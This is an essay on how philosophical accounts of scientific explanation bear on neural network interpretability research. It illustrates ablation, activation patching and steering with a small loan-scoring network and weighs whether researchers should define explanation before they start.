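# The Philosophy of Explanation in Interpretability Research on Neural Networks

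## Neural networks, interpretability and the main accounts of explanation

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what neural networks do and how they do it. Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have proposed several rival accounts of what an explanation is. It is disputed whether interpretability researchers need to adopt one of these accounts in advance. Doing so might help them design better methods, or it might mainly rule out methods that would have worked.

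### A small network and how to interfere with it

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple computing units, called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs come close to the right answers in a dataset. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, stress that programmers choose the number of layers and the kind of neuron, but the structure that turns inputs into outputs emerges in training, across millions or billions of learned numbers, and often nobody knows how it works.

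Suppose a bank trains a very small network to screen loan applications. The inputs are an applicant's yearly income and her debts, both in thousands of euros. There are two neurons and one output:

- burden = max(0, debt − 0.5 × income)
- margin = max(0, income − 20)
- score = margin − 3 × burden

The bank approves a loan when the score is zero or more. Marta earns 30 and owes 20, so her burden is 5, her margin is 10 and her score is 10 − 15 = −5. The network rejects her. "Burden" and "margin" are labels supplied by a reader. Training would produce only the numbers, and in a network of realistic size nobody knows beforehand which label, if any, fits a given neuron.

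The 5 and the 10 are activations, the numbers that parts of a network produce for a given input. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons that a researcher treats as one unit. For example, "margin minus three times burden" is a direction that one might call creditworthiness, and no single neuron represents it. Attention weights are found in transformers, the design behind current language models, but not in this network. Each attention weight is a number for how much the transformer draws on one input position, such as a word, when it processes another.

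A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. With a few thousand applications, a researcher could train one to predict from burden and margin whether an applicant is over forty. If older people tend to earn more, the probe will do better than chance, even though the bank never gave the network anyone's age. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations carry information about a property, but doesn't show whether the network uses it.

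Researchers intervene on a network to find out what it uses. Ablation disables a part of the network, most simply by setting its activation to zero. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the one recorded in another run. Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to the activations while the network is running. The table applies all three methods to Marta's case. The patches come from the run for her neighbour, who earns 32, owes 17 and gets his loan. The steering in the last row lowers burden by 2 and raises margin by 2.

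| Run | Burden | Margin | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 5 | 10 | −5 | reject |
| Neighbour | 1 | 12 | 9 | approve |
| Marta, burden ablated | 0 | 10 | 10 | approve |
| Marta, margin ablated | 5 | 0 | −15 | reject |
| Marta, neighbour's burden patched in | 1 | 10 | 7 | approve |
| Marta, neighbour's margin patched in | 5 | 12 | −3 | reject |
| Marta, steered | 3 | 12 | 3 | approve |

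### Explanandum and explanans

Philosophers call what is to be explained the explanandum, and what explains it the explanans. Most of them discuss only explanations of why something happens, not explanations of what a word means or how to bake a pie. They also agree that a statement can be true and well supported and still explain nothing. James Woodward and Lauren Ross, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, give the example of a bird guidebook, which can describe a species' appearance accurately without telling a biologist why the species looks or behaves that way. The rival accounts of explanation differ in how they distinguish explaining from merely describing.

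"Why did the network reject Marta?" can be a request for several different explanations. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) proposes sorting such requests by the part of machine learning that needs explaining (the explanandum) and the part that explains it (the explanans). These parts include the dataset D, the input-output function F, the model M that computes F, and the optimisation procedure O that trained M. If we explain Marta's score by the two neurons, M is the explanans and one output is the explanandum. If we use the neurons and how the bank trained them to explain why debt lowers scores so much under F, M and O together are the explanans and F is the explanandum. An outsider who can only submit made-up applications and watch the decisions can at best explain F by its behaviour on new data. People who disagree about whether a method "explains the network"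 may have different pairs of explanans and explanandum in mind.

### Deduction from laws

The modern debate about explanation starts from the deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means, roughly, lawful), which Hempel and Oppenheim gave in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). On this account, an explanation is a deductive argument with true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature without which the conclusion would not follow. The conclusion states the explanandum, the phenomenon to be explained. An astronomer who derives the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities has explained that position in this sense. For Hempel, such an argument explains a phenomenon by showing that one should have expected it.

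Marta's rejection easily meets Hempel's conditions. If the three formulas and the bank's cut-off are treated as the law, her score of −5 and her rejection follow from her income and debts. It is debatable whether a regularity in one bank's software counts as a law. Hempel wanted to exclude accidental truths, such as that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, but he never found a criterion that satisfied him. The formulas at least hold for people who have not applied, whereas there is no reason to think that anyone else who joined the board would have been bald.

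The standard counterexample involves a flagpole. We can derive the length of its shadow from its height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and that derivation seems to explain the shadow. We can also derive the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the same angle and the same laws. This second derivation meets every condition too, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The same problem arises for the loan network. We can derive that Marta owes 20 from the formulas, an income of 30 and a score of −5, but nobody would accept this as the reason she owes 20.

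Irrelevant premises cause a similar problem. In an example by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and no man who takes them becomes pregnant, so he does not become pregnant. Similarly, it is true that the bank rejects everyone who earns 30, owes 20 and applies on a Tuesday, but the day has no effect on the decision.

This method, in which one philosopher states conditions for a concept and others look for counterexamples, is called conceptual analysis. It has an awkward result for neural networks, because anyone who has the weights and the input can deduce the output exactly, however large and baffling the network. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, discuss a paper in which Erasmus and colleagues accept this result. On their view, standard accounts already make the outputs of deep networks explainable, and people lack an interpretation,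 meaning a second explanation that makes the first easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz find this use of the words stipulative, since computer scientists who work on explainability do not think they already have an explanation. That reply is fairly weak, because the computer scientists could be wrong about what they have. The flagpole and Tuesday examples give a better one, since they show that a derivation can be sound and still fail to identify what the result depended on.

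### Unification

Michael Friedman (1974) and Philip Kitcher (1989) kept the idea that an explanation is a deductive argument, but added a condition on how it fits with all the other arguments. On Kitcher's version, scientists explain by using a few argument patterns again and again to derive descriptions of many phenomena. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them in. The fewer and stricter the patterns and the more conclusions they yield, the better the explanation. This was meant to solve the flagpole problem. A single pattern, which traces a thing's size to how it came about and what has happened to it since, covers poles, mountains and organisms. Kitcher's account excludes a pattern that derives sizes from shadows because it would add to the number of patterns without yielding any new conclusions.

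For a unificationist, the derivation of Marta's score explains her rejection because the same formulas, with other numbers filled in, yield all the network's other decisions. On this view, a special rule for people who earn 30 and owe 20 would also entail her rejection but would explain it less well. A unificationist would also want to know whether other banks' networks contain the same arrangement.

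Unification does not always determine the direction of explanation. Eric Barnes (1992) gave the example of the solar system, where Newton's laws let an astronomer derive the planets' later positions from earlier ones, or earlier positions from later ones, with the same kinds of premises and the same number of derivations. The two patterns unify equally well, but most people think only the forward derivation explains. Kitcher's test would likewise not settle the direction of explanation in neural networks with invertible layers, whose inputs can be derived from their outputs as uniformly as the outputs from the inputs.

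### Causal processes

The obvious response to the flagpole case is that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Salmon spent decades trying to say what causation is. In 1971 he proposed that a factor is explanatory when it changes the probability of the outcome. Within a class A, the factor C is relevant to B if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). Birth control pills don't change the probability of pregnancy among men, so they don't explain why a man who takes them isn't pregnant. But probabilities alone don't determine what causes what. If one thing causes a second, which causes a third, the pattern of dependence among the three can be the same as when the second causes both of the others. In the bank's records, a postcode may well be relevant to rejection because people in poor districts earn less, even though the network never receives a postcode.

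In 1984 Salmon turned to physical processes. A causal process can carry a mark, as a baseball in flight carries a scuff. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a dent in its outline vanishes unless someone keeps making it. A causal interaction occurs when two causal processes meet and both remain changed afterwards. On this account, we explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led to it or constitute it. In the loan example, this means following electrical signals through the bank's computer from the keyboard to the word "rejected".

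Christopher Hitchcock (1995) showed that such a trace does not distinguish the properties that explain an outcome from those that don't. A billiard player's cue leaves chalk on the ball, which carries both the chalk and its momentum across the table. Both are marks on the same causal process, but only the momentum explains where the ball goes. Marta's file number likewise travels through the computer next to her debts, and a complete record of the signals would contain both without showing that the file number made no difference to the result. Salmon conceded the point in 1997 and suggested that an account combining causal processes with probabilities might succeed where neither had alone. Woodward and Ross, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, do not see how this would work.

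The size of neural networks also makes them hard to explain. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and physicists explain its pressure by averaging over them rather than tracking individual molecules. A researcher studying a network with many billions of weights is in a comparable position, and would presumably want to use averages too.

### Interventions

Woodward's account (2003) starts from experiment. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is a manipulation that affects E, if at all, only through C, as in a randomised trial. An explanation consists of the actual value of C and a generalisation that links C to E. The generalisation must also imply how E would have differed if C had been different. Woodward calls questions about such differences "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

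This resolves the earlier puzzles. Moving a lamp to lengthen the shadow does not change the pole's height. Changing Marta's file number or the weekday does not change her score, so neither belongs in the explanation. Her debts do belong, because if she had owed 18, her score would have been 1 and the bank would have approved the loan. The result depends on exactly which variable is changed. With her neighbour's income of 32, Marta would have scored exactly 0 and got the loan. But patching in her neighbour's value for margin, the neuron that depends on income alone, leaves the rejection in place, because a higher income also lowers the burden, while the patch holds the burden fixed.

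Woodward does not require explanations to cite laws either. He requires a generalisation to be invariant, which means that it holds under at least some interventions. Invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, holds until the spring is stretched too far. For an applicant with Marta's debts, each extra thousand of income adds 2.5 to the score, but only between incomes of 20 and 40 thousand. Above 40 thousand, the burden is already zero and each thousand adds 1. Below 20 thousand, there is no margin to raise and each thousand adds 1.5. The rule of 2.5 is explanatory within its range, but the three formulas give a deeper explanation because we can use them to answer more questions.

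That last thought leads to an objection which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) credits to Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake. If answering more questions makes an explanation better, the most detailed one should always win, and an account of every transistor in the bank's computer would beat "she owes too much for her income". Woodward's later answer is that coarse variables can screen off fine ones. Once burden and margin are fixed, facts about the transistors make no further difference to the score. This seems right for a network in which someone has already found the coarse variables. Finding them is most of the work in a real one. (Formal treatments of causation in networks take up the question of when a coarse description fits a fine one.)

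### Mechanisms

Biologists seldom cite laws when they explain something, and instead describe how it works. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) bases its account of explanation on this practice. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When a nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the voltage of the receiving cell. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. If a mechanism is written as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what that activity is. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) put more weight on function, defining a mechanism as a structure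 that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

Marta's rejection can then be explained by the network's parts. One neuron computes how far her debts exceed half her income, another computes how far her income exceeds 20, and the output subtracts three times the first from the second. The research programme called mechanistic interpretability aims at this type of explanation, which explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal interactions. Machamer and his colleagues confined their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology and left other fields open. Kästner and Crook argue that complex networks are best investigated like organisms, with the biologist's methods of taking a system apart by function, locating the functions and testing them by experiment. They also warn that the parts that matter need not be neurons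 and may be larger structures or spread over many neurons, which the loan network is too simple to illustrate.

Philosophers have not settled how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Carl Craver, one of the three who proposed the definition, held that Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse was only a "mechanism sketch", because it gave the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane a role without specifying the molecules that open and close them. Critics answer that leaving things out can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens proposes starting from the full causal story and weakening every premise as far as possible while the effect still follows. How much detail remains depends on the effect being explained. Explaining Marta's score of −5 requires her exact debts, but to explain only why the bank rejected her, "debts of 20" can be weakened to "debts above about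 18.3". Craver has since tried, with David Kaplan, to say when a mechanistic explanation is complete even though it omits some detail.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have generally avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. They instead offer descriptions meant to capture how scientists use the word. So the mechanistic account, which is the closest to current interpretability work, did not come with a strict definition that one could lay down in advance.

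### Questions and contexts

Bas van Fraassen (1980) departed from earlier accounts by treating an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The wording of a why-question leaves two things unstated. The first is a contrast class, the set of alternatives against which the fact is to be explained. The second is a relevance relation, which determines what kind of information counts as an answer. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why it is warped when another one is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight yesterday. They may also be asking for a cause or for the purpose of the shape.

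Marta could be asking why the bank rejected her and not her neighbour, or why it rejected her this year when it lent to her last year. These questions have different answers, and activation patching shows this because the choice of run to patch from sets the contrast. A patch from the neighbour's run points to the burden neuron, while one from Marta's own application last year might point to the margin, if she has since taken a pay cut. Räz adds that one can also contrast models, by asking why this network rejected her when the bank's old one would not have.

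Kitcher and Salmon (1987) objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. If someone defines a relation of "astral influence", then on his account the position of the planets explains the hour of a person's death, or Marta's rejection. Van Fraassen can reply that accepted science rules such relations out. But as Woodward and Ross observe, this leaves him with little to offer when scientists agree on the facts and disagree about whether a theory explains them. Much of the argument in interpretability is of this kind. Defenders of any of the other accounts can still use contrast classes, and probably should, to state precisely what the explanandum is.

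### What each account would have a researcher check

Because of these differences, the accounts require different evidence. Suppose an outsider sends the bank ten thousand invented applications and records the decisions. With enough care, she can establish what would have happened to Marta at other incomes and debts, which is what Woodward requires for the inputs. But she doesn't know the mechanism, like a doctor who knows from a randomised trial that a drug works but not how. Now suppose an engineer has the weights and a full record of the computation on Marta's application, but can't rerun it with anything altered. He can write out the deduction that Hempel and Oppenheim require, and with a log from the hardware he could trace the process that Salmon requires. To support a claim about which parts matter, he would still need ablations and patches or some substitute for them. The record of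 a single case is the wrong sort of evidence for Kitcher, who judges an explanation by how many other cases the same pattern covers. On van Fraassen's account, the engineer would need to ask Marta what she meant by her question.

A method can succeed by one account of explanation and fail by another even if the experiment is sound. In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) object that researchers on language models tend to treat explanation as a single thing that everyone will immediately recognise. They sort philosophers' accounts into logical, causal and functional ones, and argue that there is no single thing that counts as explanation.

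### Applicants, researchers and the feeling of understanding

Marta and the bank's engineers want different things. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, draws on a survey by Langer and colleagues that distinguishes five groups: users, who want to be able to use and trust a system; developers, who want to check and improve it; people affected by its decisions, such as Marta, who want fairness; the firms that deploy it; and the regulators who oversee those firms. Beisbart and Räz suspect that, for people in Marta's position, what the law calls a right to explanation is mostly a demand for justification, meaning good reasons for the decision, which she can get without knowing the network's full workings. But Räz points out that even if she asks only about the decision, the best answer may draw on the model and its training.

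Researchers want to know what a network will do in cases that nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to show how a method can fall short of this. If someone sticks a paper label naming another object on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as that object. A method that highlights the label as important for the output is accurate, but it does not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied the inside of the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the behaviour easy to explain and predict.

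An explanation can satisfy its audience, whoever they are, and still be false. Suppose the bank writes to Marta that she has not been in her job long enough. She may find this clear, but the network has no information about her job. If the network were of normal size, a printout of its weights would be accurate, but she would not understand it. Yao, following earlier work on explainable AI, therefore separates whether an explanation is accurate from whether it produces understanding, and notes that teachers often give up some accuracy to help students understand, as when they teach Newton's physics before relativity. A feeling of understanding is still some evidence that an explanation is good. Woodward and Ross cite experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations that appeal to relationships that hold up when circumstances change, which is close to what Woodward means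 by invariance. But people can also feel that they understand when the explanation identifies no such relationship.

Some philosophers have tried to make understanding depend less on feeling. Beisbart and Räz report Henk de Regt's view that understanding a theory is partly an ability, such as seeing roughly what follows from it without working through the whole derivation. This suggests that a researcher could test understanding by giving a loan officer the explanation of Marta's rejection, showing her the next twenty applications, and counting how many of the decisions she predicts correctly.

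## Arguments for and against deciding first what counts as an explanation

Philosophers fix concepts by operational definition, conceptual analysis and explication. People who ask interpretability researchers to define explanation before they start could mean any of these, and each has its own risks. An operational definition specifies which measurement or experiment determines whether a concept applies. For example, a researcher might declare that a loan officer understands the bank's network if she predicts at least 18 of its next 20 decisions.

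### Three ways to fix a concept

Conceptual analysis aims to capture a concept that people already have, so one clear counterexample can refute an analysis. The flagpole example refutes Hempel's conditions if we read them as an analysis.

Hempel did not offer them as one. He called his account an explication, a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who proposed in 1950 that we replace a vague concept with a more exact one instead of describing it. Shaheen (2017), in *Explanatory Pluralism and Philosophy of Language*, quotes Carnap's four requirements for the replacement:

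- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they have used the old one, though Carnap permits considerable differences.
- Exactness: explicit rules for its use, such as a definition, connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps scientists formulate many general statements, which for a concept outside logic means empirical laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other requirements allow.

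One of Carnap's examples of explication was "fish". Zoologists departed from sailors' use of the word and stopped counting whales as fish because they could state more generalisations about the class without them. A counterexample therefore counts less against an explication, which may revise a word's meaning, than against an analysis, which reports it. Hempel could in principle have set aside some awkward cases on these grounds. The flagpole counterexample is hard to dismiss this way, and Shaheen, who defends Hempel on other points, calls it decisive.

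Philosophers disagree about what would make an explication of explanation fruitful. In 2013, Erik Weber and colleagues at Ghent suggested that a philosophical explication is fruitful if it gives scientists clear guidelines, and they faulted Hempel for never surveying what scientists look for when they want to understand something. Shaheen answers that Hempel explicitly denied that he was describing working scientists, and that he never told them what to do. This answers the criticism, but it also gives interpretability researchers less reason to read Hempel. On either view, people can tell whether an explication is fruitful only after working with it for a while, which is a problem for anyone who wants to decide first what counts as an explanation.

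An operational definition avoids arguments about usage but ties the concept to one procedure. Suppose a researcher decides that a neuron explains a rejection if ablating it gets the applicant approved. Marta's burden neuron passes this test and her margin neuron fails. A colleague instead tests a neuron by patching in its value from an applicant who earns 40. Patching the margin neuron raises Marta's margin to 20 and her score to 5, so she gets the loan and the neuron passes. A strict operationalist would say the researchers have defined different concepts. Anyone who thinks one of them must be wrong about what explains the rejection is relying on a further standard that neither experiment provides.

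### The argument for guidance

The case for examining such standards early has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Every method comes with a standard of success, whether or not anyone has stated it.
2. Standards that nobody has examined lead to avoidable errors.
3. Philosophers have distinctions that expose those errors.
4. So researchers save effort if they apply the distinctions early.

A researcher who trains a probe to predict applicants' ages from the network's activations, and then says the network "knows" how old they are, has in effect accepted that carrying information is enough. Her standard shows in when she stops investigating and what she claims, even if she never thought about it. As Shaheen says of scientists in general, she may know that certain methods usually help her understand things without having considered what form an explanation should take. The first premise therefore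 holds, but it is rather weak, since an unexamined standard may be as harmless as many other unexamined habits.

*Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, by elsiejang1, summarises an argument that the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey made in June 2025. He argued that his field took over its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience without asking whether they suit artificial networks. Neuroscientists celebrated a "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which fires when a person sees pictures of the actress, and interpretability researchers celebrated a "Donald Trump neuron" in an image classifier. Both fields counted it as progress to show that a neuron represented something interesting.

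The second premise looks weaker if experiments expose such errors anyway. In *Against Philosophy*, a chapter of *Dreams of a Final Theory*, the physicist Steven Weinberg grants that physicists have a working philosophy, for most of them a rough-and-ready realism, but says they learned it by doing research and rarely from philosophers. That is probably good enough for many mistakes, since a second experiment can refute a hasty claim about what a neuron does.

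More data would not settle some disagreements, however. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, discusses whether deep neural networks explain the ventral visual system, a series of brain areas that deal with vision. One such network predicted how visual neurons would respond to new images much better than traditional models did. Scientists who require an accurate description of the brain's causal structure tend to deny that the networks explain anything, because the details don't match. Those who want an increase in understanding, and accept less accuracy, are more likely to say that the networks do explain the system. More recordings from the brain would not resolve this disagreement while the two groups want different things from an explanation.

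Colaço and colleagues, who are philosophers and neuroscientists, therefore make "define 'explanation'" the first of five guidelines. The other four are to specify what about the system needs explaining, what about the model explains it, how much explanatory information the model contains, and how much of that information must be intelligible and to whom. This is good evidence that unstated standards keep an argument going. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the second premise, because the paper doesn't show that any laboratory built a worse model because it lacked a definition.

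Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is, which counts against the third premise because researchers have no settled account to apply. Weinberg goes further and says he knows of nobody active in physics since the war whose research was significantly helped by philosophers. But people can use a distinction without agreeing on a definition. elsiejang1 describes how the philosopher Lucie Laplane examined cancer researchers' use of the word "stemness", the property that is supposed to make a cell a stem cell. Laplane found that the word refers to four different kinds of property, depending on tissue and environment. Different cancer therapies implicitly target different kinds, which helped explain why some therapies work only for some cancers. An oncologist can use this result without deciding which kind should be called stemness. Likewise, a follower of Salmon and a follower of Woodward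 can both ask whether a colleague is explaining one decision or the whole input-output function.

The remaining question is whether this work can be done early. Laplane worked on a concept biologists were already using, and she probably could not have found its four meanings before they used it. Weinberg doubts that physicists will know the right questions until they are close to the answers. He recalls Richard Feynman complaining that journalists always asked about the ultimate particle or the final unification of forces, when nobody knew whether those were the right questions.

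The best reply comes from the physicist Carlo Rovelli. In *Physics Needs Philosophy. Philosophy Needs Physics* (2018), he attacks what he calls the "why not?" ideology, the attitude that any idea deserves study so long as nobody has falsified it. He blames it for a great deal of useless theoretical work, because there are too many possibilities for anyone to hit on a good one by chance. Interpretability researchers also have more ways of dividing up a network than they could ever try, so they need something to narrow the choice. Weinberg agrees that a physicist could do nothing without preconceptions, but denies that philosophers have generally supplied the right ones. So Rovelli's reply shows that researchers need some standard from the start, but not where they should get it.

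### A position paper and its objectors

The fullest application of the guidance argument to interpretability is *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a position paper by Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, a group of philosophers and computer scientists in Copenhagen. They argue that the field needs philosophy as a continuing partner to clarify its concepts, refine its methods and assess the epistemic and ethical stakes of interpreting AI systems. Empirical work on its own, they say, may rest on unexamined assumptions about what counts as a good explanation or the right level of analysis. They illustrate this with the open problems of how to decompose networks, what features are, and how to detect deception.

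Williams and colleagues use the philosophy of mechanisms to argue for accepting a wider range of methods. They hold that there is more than one correct way to divide up a network, whereas some interpretability researchers speak of carving it at its joints, as if there were only one. Biologists, they point out, study mechanisms at many levels, from ecosystems down to molecules, and no level is uniquely mechanistic. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They also reject the sharp contrast between studying a network's insides and studying its behaviour, because researchers can only establish what a part does by looking at its effect on the whole.

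The original June 2025 version of the paper answers four objections. The first is that armchair theorising won't lead to progress. Williams and colleagues call this a valid worry about traditions that argue from first principles, and concede that armchair philosophy of interpretability "may be a non-starter". But they point out that philosophers need not work that way, and that some now try to replicate experiments or turn concepts into tests.

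Another objection is that interpretability researchers can do their own philosophy. Williams and colleagues agree that scientists have done so, citing Alan Turing, but reply that doing it well takes training and knowledge of the literature, and that people without code to write are often better placed to question how a problem has been framed. Others may object that philosophers don't know enough about machine learning. Williams and colleagues answer that a growing number do, and that collaborators need complementary skills more than equal ones. A final objection is that the field already draws on philosophers such as Judea Pearl, Daniel Dennett and Imre Lakatos, but Williams and colleagues find this borrowing selective and incomplete.

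Most of these replies concern who should do the philosophy. Sharkey's case suggests that a researcher can do at least some of it, so the second reply seems overstated. The concession about armchair philosophy matters more for the question of order. If useful philosophy has to draw on recent experiments, philosophers cannot finish it before the experiments begin, and the field has to keep asking what counts as an explanation as the research proceeds. Williams and colleagues would accept this, since they want a continuing partnership and say that philosophy has no ready-made answers. But it is a more modest claim than their title, and their examples show more clearly that philosophy can help the field than that the field needs it.

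### The argument from exclusion

The opposing argument is a reconstruction. Its parts come from Weinberg's chapter, from the armchair objection, and from a remark by Colaço and colleagues that what one generation finds unintelligible can become the bedrock of another's science. Put together, they give this:

1. Philosophers drew their accounts of explanation from past examples.
2. Neural networks may need explanations unlike those examples.
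3. Researchers who use an account as an entry test reject some methods without trying them.
4. Methods that nobody tries cannot correct the account.

If all four are true, a mistaken account could last a long time and nobody would notice what it cost.

Philosophers developed their accounts of explanation from examples such as planets, shadows, gases and nerve cells, not neural networks. Shaheen, who believes that a single account of explanation is possible, admits that even the best general theories run into difficulties when extended from familiar toy cases to the special sciences. He also quotes Wittgenstein's warning against nourishing one's thinking with only one kind of example. A defender of Woodward could say that his account applies beyond the examples behind it, since one can ask "what would have happened if this had been different?" about anything. But Hempel's conditions were worded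 just as generally and still failed on the flagpole example.

That does not yet show that networks need a new kind of explanation. In Rovelli's view, the radical ideas that worked in physics came either from overwhelming data or from contradictions inside successful theories. Kepler, for example, used ellipses only to approximate the orbit of Mars and was astonished when they worked better than his own model. By this standard, someone who wants a new kind of explanation should first show where the old kinds fail.

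Yet Rovelli's own history also supports the second premise. Astronomers once thought their task was to find the right combination of circles, and physicists after Newton thought theirs was to find the forces between bodies. Both were wrong about what form the answer would take. Weinberg gives the more recent example of quarks. Physicists had always been able to break a composite thing into its parts, so they were baffled in the 1960s when nobody could knock a quark out of a proton. According to the theory they adopted in the 1970s, a quark can never be isolated. If physicists had insisted beforehand that real constituents must be separable, they would have rejected the right explanation.

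### Positivism and the electron

Researchers may not use a definition of explanation to decide what qualifies as one, and a philosopher's definition affects their work only if some of them accept it. Weinberg reports Paul Feyerabend's complaint that some philosophers had defined scientific explanation so narrowly that one theory could not explain another. That definition would have left particle physicists with nothing to do, but they continued their work.

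Weinberg's main example is the positivist scientists, who decided first that every part of a theory must refer to something observable in principle. Followers of the physicist Ernst Mach therefore objected to atoms. In their view, a chemist could report that two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, but should not add that this is because a water molecule has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Weinberg thinks their resistance delayed the acceptance of statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the energies of a system's many small parts.

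In 1897 J. J. Thomson measured how electric and magnetic fields bend cathode rays, which stream from a metal plate in a vacuum tube. The bending was consistent with particles that had a fixed ratio of mass to charge and much less mass than an atom. Thomson concluded that he had found a constituent of all atoms, the electron. Walter Kaufmann did the same experiment at about the same time and got a more accurate value for the ratio. But Kaufmann was a positivist, and reported only that whatever flows in a cathode ray has a certain ratio of mass to charge. Thomson went on to find particles with the same ratio in radioactivity and coming off heated metals, and made an early measurement of the electron's charge. Weinberg doubts that Thomson would have done any of this if he had not taken the unseen particle seriously.

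If Weinberg is right about Kaufmann's motives, the third premise needs a small correction. Kaufmann ran the experiment, and ran it better than Thomson did, but his philosophy kept him from drawing the conclusion that would have suggested the next experiments.

The case also provides the best answer to the fourth premise. Physicists still discovered the electron despite Kaufmann's restraint, because Thomson, in Cambridge, didn't share it. By 1908 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, until then an opponent of atoms, had accepted them, citing Thomson's measurement of the charge and experiments on tiny particles suspended in liquids. So a field can correct a bad standard if some of its members ignore it, though the correction may be slow and does not reach everyone. Mach still rejected atoms in 1910.

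Weinberg thinks positivism did as much harm as good, but he also reports its successes. Positivism helped Einstein give up the idea that two events are simultaneous in some absolute sense, because he found no measurement that would give the same answer for all observers. In 1925 Heisenberg left the paths of electrons out of his new mechanics because nobody could observe them. Rovelli relies on the same two cases and says that both theories would have been inconceivable without the philosophy of the time.

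Einstein and Heisenberg made progress by refusing to use a concept, so ruling things out in advance is not always a loss. The difference from Mach's case may be how broadly they applied the rule. Einstein used it against one notion that he could find no way to measure, while Mach used it against an entire theory that already explained chemistry and heat. Heisenberg recalled that when he defended the rule to Einstein in 1926, Einstein said that every theory contains unobservable quantities and that his own earlier use of the rule was nonsense.

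Rovelli also argues, following Aristotle, that people who deny the use of philosophy are doing philosophy. Weinberg was certainly not doing physics when he wrote his chapter, but this doesn't refute him, because one can use philosophy to conclude that physicists don't need philosophers. Rovelli traces the views of Weinberg and other critics to logical positivism, as corrected by Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn, and accuses them of thinking that the method of science is settled. This fits Weinberg badly, because positivism is his main target and he calls it foolhardy to assume that we know even the terms in which a final theory will be stated, which is close to Rovelli's own view.

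### Temperature

Both arguments assume that researchers either accept an account of explanation before they start or do without one. The philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer suggests a third position, in which researchers revise their definitions and experiments in turn, using each to correct the other.

Early users of thermometers had a problem similar to the one about Marta's neurons. If we mark 0 and 100 on mercury, alcohol and water thermometers at the same two temperatures and divide each scale evenly, their readings differ in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, according to Chang's figures in NYU's lecture notes on his book *Inventing Temperature*. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, we would need a thermometer we already trusted. An operationalist can say that there are three kinds of temperature.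 A conventionalist can pick one instrument as the standard, perhaps the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. A realist thinks that at most one of the thermometers is right, but has no obvious way to find out which.

In the nineteenth century Victor Regnault made progress in measuring temperature without first defining true temperature, by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C. This did not prove that air thermometers were correct, but it gave physicists a reason to prefer them, assuming only that one situation should not have several temperatures at once. Lord Kelvin later defined temperature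 without reference to any particular substance, and his 1854 definition used the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in to the heat it gives out. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so physicists then had to work out how their real thermometers related to the new definition.

Chang calls this pattern "epistemic iteration", which an episode of The HPS Podcast with him describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. Rovelli makes the same point with the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of a sailor who has to rebuild his boat while sailing it.

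For interpretability, this would mean adopting a working definition of explanation and revising it in light of results. Regnault's test applies fairly directly. A researcher who defines importance by ablation can check whether a neuron's measured importance stays the same when she replaces its activation with zero, its average, or a value from another run. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the definition or the question, and she can learn this without knowing what true importance is. Even if the results agree, ablation may still be measuring the wrong thing.

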